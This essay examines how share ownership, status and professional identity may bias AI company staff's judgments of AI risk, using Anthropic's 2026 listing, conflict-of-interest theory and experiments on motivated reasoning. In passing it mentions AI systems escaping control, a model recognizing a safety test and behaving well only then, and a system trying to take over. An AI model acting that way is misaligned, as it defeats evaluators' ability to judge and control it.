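# How money, status and identity affect the risk judgments of people who build AI

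## What counts as a stake, and what would it mean for one to bias a judgment of risk?

The companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ many of the people who know the technology best, and governments, journalists and the public rely on those people to judge how dangerous it is. The possible harms range from AI-assisted fraud to systems escaping human control and, on some accounts, ending human life. A risk assessment is a judgment of how likely and how severe such a harm is, made to inform a decision such as whether to release a new model.

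A stake is something a person could gain or lose depending on how people judge a risk. Many of the people who assess the risks of AI have a stake because they own shares in AI companies, owe their standing to the field, or think of themselves as the ones who will build AI safely. Stakes are especially large at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models and whose shares have made some employees very rich. Whether stakes bias expert judgment is an old question, and much of its vocabulary comes from medicine, where drug companies pay some of the doctors who prescribe their drugs and some of the scientists who test them.

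### Conflict of interest

The usual starting point is a 1993 definition by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, which Spevick (2003) quotes in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. In a conflict of interest, professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. Thompson's example of a secondary interest is financial gain, but the wish to be promoted, to be recognized or to help a friend also qualifies. Most secondary interests are respectable, and they become a problem only when they weigh more in a professional decision than they should.

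Later medical usage speaks of a risk where Thompson spoke of a tendency. On that reading, a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could improperly influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. Saying that a scientist has one therefore does not accuse them of bias. People often take offense at the term and answer that they would never let money sway them, which may be true but does not remove the conflict. Rules address situations because outsiders can seldom establish what moved a person, and a serious attempt would mean prying into private affairs. A better reply than denying bias is "Judge my results and leave my finances out of it," but this works only where the audience can check the results before any damage occurs. Patients usually cannot do that, and neither can most of the people who would bear the risks of AI.

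Conflicts also vary in severity. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to the person's income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The possible harm grows with the number of people the decision affects, and shrinks if someone independent reviews it. An employee of a frontier AI company has a severe conflict on every one of these measures, however honest they are, if they hold its shares, choose which safety tests count, and answer only to colleagues who hold the same shares. A university researcher whose pension fund includes technology stocks has a mild one.

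Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with money because regulators can count it, not because it corrupts more than ambition does. Some critics of the medical rules object that this focus distracts from career hopes and attachment to one's own ideas. In AI, where many people joined for a mission, the objection deserves more weight than it usually gets.

### Money, status and identity as sources of commitment

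A stake can also commit people to a course of action, because abandoning it would mean losing something they value or part of their identity. Fontaine's *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology* traces two traditions of thinking about commitment. Economists treat it as a decision to bind oneself, while sociologists treat it more as something that happens to people as a result of their social circumstances. The sociological version fits a career better, since few people decide on a particular day to make their job hard to leave.

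In 1960 the sociologist Howard Becker described how people become committed to a consistent line of activity by making "side bets", which link outside interests to it. For example, a house buyer who bets a friend that she will not go above a certain price has a reason to hold firm that has nothing to do with the house. In working life people make such bets without noticing, often just by taking part in an organization. An engineer joins an AI company and receives equity (shares, options or other rights to part of the company's value) that vests, or becomes hers, over several years. She moves to a new city, persuades two friends to join, and speaks in public for the company's safety plan. None of this affects whether the company's next model is dangerous, but it gives her more to lose if she concludes that the model is too dangerous to work on.

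Tests of the theory have had mixed results. *A Re-examination of the Side-Bet Theory as Applied to Organizational Commitment* (1990) pooled 50 published studies and found only weak correlations between 11 side-bet variables and commitment to an employer. *Side-Bet Theory and the Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment* (2004), a survey of 202 employees, found strong support. All seven kinds of side bet it covered were associated with a stronger sense that leaving would mean sacrifice, and that sense fully accounted for the link between side bets and plans to quit. The later survey used a revised measure designed to capture sacrifice in particular, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both papers studied attachment to an employer, and neither measured whether side bets alter what people think is true.

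The model named in the 2004 title comes from the psychologists John Meyer and Natalie Allen, who in 1991 distinguished three kinds of organizational commitment. People with affective commitment stay because they want to, those with continuance commitment because they need to, and those with normative commitment because they feel they ought to. For continuance commitment, *Hooked and Distracted*, a recent study of social media use and work, lists financial, social and psychological losses among the drawbacks of leaving. Money and status both count, since a researcher who resigns may give up unvested shares, a respected position, early knowledge of new results and the company of people whose opinion she values.

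A professional identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from an occupation, employer or mission. Someone who sees herself as one of the people making AI safe cannot sell that self-image as she could sell a share. In *Social Identities and Commitments at Work*, John Meyer, Thomas Becker and Rolf van Dick (2006) proposed that such identities lead to commitments, and that identities affect motivation and behavior at least partly through those commitments.

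It is an open question which stake biases judgment most, and insiders do not always name money. In the discussion under Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an employee of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, listed social surroundings, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know as real pressures on judgment. The employee thought the value of Anthropic equity contributed only a tiny fraction of the pressure. One person's introspection is weak evidence, but it is a reason to consider stakes other than equity.

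### Belief, public statement and conduct

"Bias" can refer to an effect on what a person believes about a risk, what she says about it, or what she does. Her belief is the probability she would privately give. Her statements are what she tells colleagues, regulators or the press, and her actions include approving a release, signing a petition or resigning. A stake can change any one of these without changing the others. An investor may think the danger is grave but keep quiet because talking about it lowers the share price. A manager may believe in the danger, speak openly about it, and still approve the launch because a delay would cost too much.

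The harder case is the manager who reads every ambiguous test result as reassuring and then sincerely reports that the model is safe. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favor a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Unlike a liar, the manager is also deceiving herself. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes how motivated reasoning can enter research at every step, from choosing a design likely to produce marketable findings to reading measurements that look objective. It says this may be more serious than deliberate misconduct, because those affected do not know that their behavior has changed. Their lack of awareness also makes self-reports hard to use. When the Anthropic employee wrote that they hardly ever noticed equity in decisions, another commenter replied that not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect,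 and the employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably worry about this.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, makes a related distinction between two effects of equity. It can distort what an employee believes, for example in a safety evaluation. It can also produce what Carlsmith calls misalignment, where the employee sees the facts correctly but what is best for a shareholder is not best for the world. His own case shows that a person's stake and conduct can be a poor guide to their beliefs about risk. He wrote that technology of the kind Anthropic builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He still took the job and planned, for the time being, to accept the equity. His decision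 may be consistent with his beliefs if he thinks a careful person does more good inside such a company than outside it.

### Influence, selection and strategic speech

Suppose a survey finds that people with a stake in AI judge it safer than people without one. There are three possible explanations. The stake may have changed their beliefs (influence). People who already thought AI was safe may have been more likely to take a job in AI or stay in one. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises because people with certain views join or leave them. Or the people with a stake may say AI is safer than they believe it is (strategic speech).

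An invented example shows how strategic speech, influence and selection add up. Employees of AI companies tell a survey that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent on average, while outside experts say 15 percent, a gap of ten points. Privately, the employees believe it is 8 percent. If they had never joined the companies, they would believe it was 10 percent. Strategic speech then accounts for three points of the gap (8 minus 5), influence for two (10 minus 8) and selection for five (15 minus 10). This breakdown assumes that the outside experts answer candidly and have no stake themselves, which is unlikely to be entirely true.

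The survey gives only the 5 and the 15. To learn the private figure, a researcher needs anonymous questionnaires, internal messages, bets that reward candor, or testimony from people who have left and have nothing more to lose. The figure a person would give if she had never gained the stake is harder to find. A researcher can ask her before and after she gains it, but a new employee also sees unreleased models and internal test results, which may give her good reasons to change her mind. Everyone's views also shift as the technology advances, so the comparison needs similar people who did not gain a stake, such as candidates who turned down an offer. Even the earlier answer can mislead if someone who hopes for a job has begun to think like an employee. Carlsmith published his views shortly before starting at Anthropic, which makes them a useful baseline, though he already owned shares in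 other companies whose value moves with AI.

The cleanest way to test whether a stake influences judgment is to assign it at random, because earlier opinions then cannot explain a later difference between the groups. But nobody assigns equity in frontier AI companies at random, and experiments on biased belief have to use small sums and roles that last an afternoon. These experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strongly it affects someone with a fortune at risk.

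A stake may also begin to influence judgment long after someone chooses a job. *Life's chances and choices*, a study of how people become locked into careers, followed two solicitors, one successful and one not. It found some support for Becker's side bets, but gave more importance to the way people rationalize events afterwards, which helped them persist. Two careers are thin evidence, but it is plausible that people act first and later adjust their beliefs to fit.

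Selection can act on findings as well as on people. *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* describes a review of 37 studies of financial ties in biomedical research. Eleven of them found that industry-sponsored research tends to reach conclusions that favor industry. The review's lead author, Justin Bekelman, said this could have many causes, including that journals publish positive results more often. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, added that companies do not submit their negative results. So the published record could favor sponsors even if every scientist involved were unbiased.

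The three effects can also offset each other. If worried people tend to join a company that advertises its concern for safety, and working there then makes them less worried, a survey may show no average difference between its staff and outsiders. Equal averages therefore don't rule out an effect of stakes.

### Why AI risk leaves room for bias

Wishful thinking is harder to correct in estimates of AI catastrophe than in weather forecasts or estimates of frequent harms such as fraud. A forecaster can check her prediction the next day, and fraud analysts can count cases, but an AI catastrophe has not happened and may happen at most once. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another at 5 percent, and ten years pass without disaster. The first expert gave that outcome a probability of about 90 percent and the second about 60 percent, so the decade favors the lower estimate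 by only three to two, and either expert could defend keeping their opinion.

The evidence available in the meantime is ambiguous, because a model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognized the test. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's post suggested that anyone equity could sway was the wrong person for the job. Another replied that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake, and that even honorable people tend to rationalize when the evidence is ambiguous.

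Even people who agreed on the evidence would still have to use discretion in deciding whether to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who was working at Anthropic but speaking for himself in an interview quoted in the same discussion, said he would want to stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If there were a strong enough case that the system was not trying to take over, he saw no good reason to pause. For cases in between, his answer would depend on what a pause would accomplish, including whether rivals and governments would follow or would laugh and carry on. He called this an "inherently difficult political judgement". An employee who would lose money from a pause could easily conclude that it would achieve nothing.

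People who warn about AI risk can have a stake too. A researcher who has built her career on those warnings, and whose friends all share her alarm, has something to lose by changing her mind.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

If someone who owns shares in an AI company says its model is safe, it does not follow from her shares that the model is unsafe. That inference is a fallacy, a form of the argument *ad hominem*. Whether the model is safe depends on the model, and her belief could be true even if greed alone produced it. People who dismiss an executive's warning as advertising can commit the same fallacy.

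A motive affects how much weight a person's unsupported word deserves. Suppose an evaluator without a stake would call a safe model safe 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 20 percent of the time. She is nearly five times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one, so her approval is useful evidence of safety. If a stake raises the 20 percent to 80, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and her approval is almost no evidence of safety, though it is still not evidence of danger. If she publishes her data and methods, listeners can examine those and care less about who she is. Outsiders often can't do this with AI because the strongest models and many of the tests stay inside the companies, so they have to decide how far to trust people who have a stake in the answer.

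## How much money do the builders of AI stand to gain or lose?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Investors in its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, paid a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It was the first company devoted mainly to frontier AI to list its shares. Listing required Anthropic to publish what its founders and directors own and when its staff may sell, so outsiders know far more about financial stakes there than at its rivals.

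### Who owns what at Anthropic

Investors in Anthropic's IPO paid $83 a share. At that price, the company's 5,300 employees held equity worth an estimated $232 billion, a mean of about $44 million each, and each of the seven founders held about $19.9 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*).

The $232 billion estimate probably excludes the founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, non-founder staff, former staff and consultants could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day of trading. They could sell at most 10 percent of their holdings, so they had roughly 3.2 billion shares, worth $262 billion, and current employees could plausibly own $232 billion of that. If the estimate included the founders' $139 billion, everyone else would average less than $18 million.

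The median employee's holding is probably far below the mean of $44 million. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. If those 400 averaged $250 million (an invented figure), the other 4,900 would average $27 million, and their holdings would also be very unequal because the share price rose so fast. It was $5.61 in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were worth almost $15 million at the IPO, while shares worth $1 million at the later price were worth $1.4 million. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so more than four in five of the present staff joined after that.

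Anthropic's share price has swung widely since the listing. It reached $115.10 on the first day and fell to $73.85 on November 25, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On December 4 it was $126, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. If an employee with the mean holding sold nothing, the holding's value would have fallen from about $61 million to $39 million in under a week, then risen past $66 million.

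Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 237 million shares after the offering for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, and 238 million for his sister Daniela, its co-founder and president. Her figure includes options and stock units that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who said his view of a pause would depend partly on how rivals and governments responded. A household's stake can be much larger than one person's employment contract suggests.

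Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly cast 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, however many of their own shares they sell. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company chooses most of the board. Outside investors therefore cannot vote the founders out for delaying a model, but the founders' own financial interests could still influence their decisions.

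### How equity ties a person to the company

AI companies pay their staff in two main kinds of equity. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share at a later date. An employee who leaves early normally forfeits whatever has not vested. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested. The other $48 billion depended mostly on employees staying. Unvested equity gives employees a reason to keep their jobs, but it gives them a reason to call a model safe only if they expect to lose their jobs for calling it dangerous.

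Before a company goes public, employees can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a buyer. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, to a limit of $2 million each. A second sale followed in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky were among the sellers. Selling makes a person's wealth depend less on the company, because cash keeps its value if the company fails. But someone who sold $2 million of shares in 2025 gave up stock that would have been worth nearly $30 million at the IPO, and colleagues who saw that have a reason to keep their shares.

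After a listing, a lock-up usually applies, which is an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period, customarily 180 days according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's terms were looser at first. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent once the company publishes its 2026 results. The founders each sold about 3.4 million shares in the IPO, for $280 million, and must keep most of the rest for up to a year, although they may transfer up to 29 percent after about six months.

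Later sales by staff will be slow. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most employees will have to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic is requiring 60 for many of its staff. The plans guard against insider trading and let executives talk to staff more openly about sensitive matters.

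Restrictions on selling shares affect which dangers an employee has a financial reason to care about. If she can sell soon after a release that excites investors, she profits even if the model later causes a scandal. If she has to hold her shares until after the scandal, it costs her money too, so a long lock-up gives her some reason for caution. But it also prevents her from selling when she sees a worrying test result, so she is left hoping that the result is wrong.

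### Other AI companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is not publicly traded. In March 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May a court removed one obstacle to a listing by dismissing a suit in which Elon Musk, a cofounder and early donor, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Musk plans to appeal. In June OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed the plan (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Until it lists, staff who want to sell their shares depend on sales that the company arranges, such as one in October 2025 in which current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares.

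Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. His standing still rises and falls with the company.

Other builders of frontier AI hold shares in companies that also have other businesses. Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion. Staff at Google DeepMind receive shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. A decision about one model therefore affects these employees' wealth less than it would at a company that only makes AI. Suppose AI models make up 30 percent of a parent company's value, and a delay cuts the value of that part by 10 percent. The parent's shares then fall by 3 percent, and an employee with $10 million of them loses $300,000. The same holding in a company that only makes AI would lose $1 million. Google also owns shares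 in Anthropic, so Google DeepMind's staff gain a little when that competitor does well.

Meta competed for researchers in 2025 with very large pay packages. That June, Altman, a rival with reason to complain, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The form of such a package matters as much as its size, because delaying a model can reduce the value of shares that vest over four years but not of cash already paid.

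### What a delayed release would cost an employee

Suppose that Anthropic postpones a model after a bad safety test, and its shares fall by 10 percent from the IPO price.

| Holder | Value at $83 a share | Loss from a 10 percent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | $19.9 billion | $2 billion |
| Early hire with $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Employee with the mean holding | $44 million | $4.4 million |
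| Recent hire (invented) | $2 million | $200,000 |

Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers (Fore, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Even at $850,000 a year, the loss for an employee with the mean holding is more than five years' base pay.

Calling the model safe would not guarantee that she avoids the $4.4 million loss, however, because her opinion may not change the decision. Her expected gain is the loss multiplied by the chance that it does. For an engineer with no part in the release, that chance might be one in 10,000, which makes a favorable opinion worth $440. If she runs the safety test and her report has a 20 percent chance of determining the decision, a favorable report is worth $880,000. A founder has far more say and about 450 times as much at stake. Most of the financial pressure on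 a company's decisions therefore falls on a few people, and the total wealth of its staff is a poor measure of that pressure. This arithmetic describes someone who calculates what she would gain, but motivated reasoning doesn't require that calculation.

Releasing a dangerous model could also cost her money. Suppose an accident would halve the share price, and a delay would prevent the accident but lower the price by 10 percent. A 20 percent chance of losing half the price is an expected loss of 10 percent, so she would expect to lose less by releasing the model unless she put the chance of an accident at 20 percent or higher. The people the accident would hurt would want a much lower threshold, because the share price reflects only the part of the damage that the company ends up paying for. If the accident killed everyone, the share price would no longer matter to anyone, so her shares give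 her no extra reason to avoid the worst outcome.

The 10 percent fall is only an assumption. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the stock price would react to safety decisions that hurt the business, and that investors would then pressure the company. The first real case came nine days after the article appeared. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but the shares opened about 7 percent higher, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise added more than $3 million to the mean holding.

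The episode shows that an employee cannot assume a delay will make her poorer, but it does not show that investors reward caution. The shares had already begun to recover from their low, and rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Six weeks is also a short time, though Amodei still wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A year-long pause while rivals carried on could have a very different effect on the price.

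### Whether the rich have less to gain

People who already have tens of millions of dollars may gain little from more, and there is some evidence for this. When Anthropic lost about $109 billion of market value on its second day of trading, several AI employees in San Francisco said they had largely ignored the fall, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic's turbulent trading debut*. They were more interested in the news that Claude had solved a mathematical problem open for 167 years. But they could do nothing about the fall, so their calm does not show how they would treat a loss that their own report might cause.

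The strength of the reply depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. On that assumption, losing a tenth of one's wealth hurts a billionaire as much as a millionaire, and being rich offers no protection, because equity losses grow in proportion to the holding. The reply is stronger if satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm. An employee who falls from $44 million to $39.6 million will hardly live any differently, and a founder with $280 million in cash will notice no change in daily life.

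The reply fits recent hires worst, since much of what they have is unvested and whether they can buy a house may still depend on it. It also treats money only as a means to comfort, though some people use wealth to measure their success against other people's. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expected the new fortunes at Anthropic to raise egos and the "sense of stakes".

Anthropic's leaders seem to think that money still matters. Fore relays reports that Amodei has worried about keeping staff who are committed to the mission, and that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if a safety decision made the stock worthless. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. The question may screen out people who care mainly about money, but some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching, so a good answer may show only that the candidate prepared.

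### Whether pledges remove the interest

All seven Anthropic founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If they keep the promise, each will have about $4 billion left. A 10 percent fall in the share price would then cost each founder about $400 million, a fifth of the loss without the pledge. Such promises are not always kept, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in the same article, finds that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes.

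People who are certain to keep a pledge to donate still have a stake in the share price, because it determines how much they can give. For a generous person, this motive may be stronger than the wish for comfort. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, but if $5,000 can save a life, the thousandth gift of $5,000 does about as much good as the first. Someone who believes this and plans to donate her whole $44 million could see a 10 percent fall as 880 lives lost. Her motive is admirable, but like a greedy colleague's, it gives her a reason to hope that the model is safe. Unlike the colleague, she presumably also cares about the people whom a dangerous model would harm, which should pull her the other way.

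Anthropic's matching scheme increases the amount of money that depends on its share price. Protos reports that the company donates one share for every share donated by staff whose offer letters date from May 17, 2024 or later. Suppose an employee pledges half of her $44 million in shares and the company matches it in full. If the shares fall by 10 percent before the charities receive and sell them, she loses $2.2 million and the charities lose $4.4 million. The total loss is $6.6 million, compared with $4.4 million if she had pledged nothing.

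Giving can also bring power inside the company. Anthropic is issuing its employees a special class of shares that carry votes on a few matters but no financial return. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees pledge to charity, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust that chooses most of the board. If that reading is right, employees who pledge shares have less personal wealth at stake and more say over the trust, which was designed to be free of financial interests.

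Outside the company, donors gain influence over anyone who hopes for their money, and nonprofits are already preparing for the donations. If some of the money goes to groups that study AI risk or campaign about it, people who have never worked for Anthropic will also stand to lose when its shares fall.

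## How can a financial interest change what people believe?

Owning shares in an AI company can change what an engineer believes about its models, even if she never calculates how much a favorable safety report would earn her. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how wishes affect beliefs, usually in students with a few dollars at stake. Economists later modeled how wishful beliefs spread through an organization.

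### Uneven standards of proof

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The case is biased because they search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. They do not notice that they would have found others if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

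An experiment by Kunda and a colleague shows how modest the distortion can be. Students saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions, and expected to play a trivia game either with him or against him. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than the others did. They still rated him above average, as his score warranted, but they thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it. The roles were assigned at random, so earlier opinions cannot explain the difference.

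People also hold evidence to a higher standard when they dislike its conclusion. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women who read that the risk was mild, so the heavy consumers' doubts probably did not come just from knowing more about caffeine. In a later experiment, readers rated a caffeine study's methods as less sound if its findings threatened their own habits, though they could still tell its strong points from its weak ones. When supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters crime, each side complained of small samples and missing controls in the study that contradicted its view. Kunda conceded that this last result might not reflect what people wanted to believe, since the two sides already disagreed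 and people may find a study less plausible when it contradicts something they have reason to believe.

Uneven standards can greatly change the result of a safety evaluation, even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a dangerous model fails a safety test 80 percent of the time. A team that runs the test once will pass the model 20 percent of the time. Now suppose the team accepts any pass, but responds to a failure by looking for a bug in the test and running it again. This is defensible, because tests do have bugs. But if the runs are independent, the dangerous model will pass 36 percent of the time when the team allows one rerun, and 49 percent when it allows two.

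If Kunda is right, wishful thinking is easier when evidence is plentiful and ambiguous than when it is clear. In one experiment, men who expected to date a woman liked her no more than men who expected only to meet her briefly. They knew only her tastes in things like food and colors, which gave them little to justify a more favorable view. The staff of an AI company have plenty of evidence they could use to justify what they want to believe, because they see large numbers of test results and can interpret many of them in more than one way.

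Wanting to be right does not reliably prevent bias. People who know in advance that they will have to justify a judgment think harder and make fewer careless errors. But Kunda suspected that people who also want a particular answer might spend the extra effort defending it, so their bias could be stronger when a mistake would be more serious. Nobody had seriously tested this by 1990.

### Reading the same file from opposite sides

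Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues used a Texas lawsuit to test how taking a side affects judgment. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them. Each then predicted what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, with a reward for coming close. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they didn't agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

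Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reported in *Creating Convergence* that plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as high, on average, as defendants did. The difference was expensive for both sides, because a plaintiff who expects a large award will turn down a reasonable offer. In their experiment, predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

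A gap like this could arise because people read the file in a biased way, or because they reach a fair estimate and then persuade themselves to abandon it. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, separated these explanations by varying when participants learned which side they were on. Some knew before they opened the file, and others learned only after they had read it and made their predictions. Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe this design and its small stakes of $1 for every $10,000 in the case, plus a $1 bonus for a prediction within $5,000 of the award.

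Among participants who knew their side from the start, plaintiffs predicted about $18,600 more than defendants. Among those who learned their side only after predicting, the gap was about $6,900, which must have been chance. In the first group, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second. Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated, so the additional failures came from knowing it while reading the case. By the same logic, an AI evaluator who has owned shares throughout a safety test cannot undo their influence by deciding to ignore them when she writes her conclusion.

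The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data assigned most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication a success. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments explained the whole effect of knowing their roles on settlement, which fits Kunda's account of where bias enters.

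Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favored that side, consistent with the original study. Reminding them that predicting calls for more neutrality than advocating does made no difference.

Babcock and Loewenstein got a similar result when they warned participants about the bias. The participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In the 1997 experiment, with 98 business students, some participants did this before predicting the award. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and failures to settle fell from 35 percent of pairs to 4 percent.

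### Paying people to be accurate

Participants in a role-play may say what they think the role calls for, rather than what they believe. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, therefore collected both a public and a private judgment from the same people. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a fictitious company. The advisers commented publicly on their clients' valuations. The experimenters then asked the advisers for a private estimate, told them to be as impartial as they could, and paid them $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

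In their private estimates, sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers had been assigned to sides at random, so selection cannot explain the gap. Deliberate slanting is also an unlikely explanation, because a slanted private estimate could only cost the adviser money.

However, money did not seem to influence the advisers. Some received a fixed fee, some a share in their client's success, and some the prospect of further business if the client was pleased. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates, and even advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from helping their client, leaned toward the client. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to someone with a known preference matters more than the fee. Their experiment was too small to settle this. Its 56 advisers were split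 across three kinds of pay and two sides, or about nine per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

The advisers knew their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a follow-up experiment, advisers could bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of that figure. Fifty-seven percent took the bet, but only 25 percent of estimates were close enough. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, an earlier article on the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their realizing it. Penalties for fraud do little to prevent this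 kind of bias because they deter only people who know what they are doing. In some experiments, even disclosing a conflict has made advice worse.

The design is weakened by the fact that advisers gave their private estimates after their public ones. They may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said, in which case the bias came from speaking in public and not from having a client. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that working professionals would feel the pressure to be consistent more strongly. An AI researcher who has told a newspaper that her company's model is safe has a much stronger reason to stay consistent than a student who has filled in a form.

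Three dollars is also a weak incentive to be accurate. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) offered participants a substantial reward for correctly predicting a court's ruling. The participants had acted as defense counsel or prosecutor and had since given up the role, but their predictions still favored their old side. The researchers' explanation is that people play down or distort information until it forms a coherent case for the option they favor, and continue to be influenced by that case after they no longer have a reason to build it. Because the bias persists after people leave the role and lose its motive, Spamann (2024) calls it "role-induced bias" rather than motivated reasoning.

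The choice of term matters in practice. If an AI employee is optimistic because she wants her shares to rise, selling them should weaken her optimism. If she is optimistic because she has spent years making the company's case to recruits, journalists and officials, her optimism will remain after she sells.

### Ownership and attention

Owning something is a simpler kind of stake than having a side or a client, as people did in these experiments. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, gave people information about the quality of goods that they either owned or did not own. Owners became more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. A theory of wishful thinking predicts the optimism but not the pessimism. Compared with what probability theory prescribes, people overreacted to news about their own goods, while their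 learning about other goods was close to correct.

The researchers traced this to attention. People notice news about what they own, and so give too much weight to the latest piece of it. Owners tend to demand more for a good than non-owners will pay for it, a pattern called the endowment effect. Because owners gave recent news too much weight, this effect doubled after good news and disappeared after bad news. Survey data on stock market expectations showed a similar link between owning shares and extrapolating too far from recent events.

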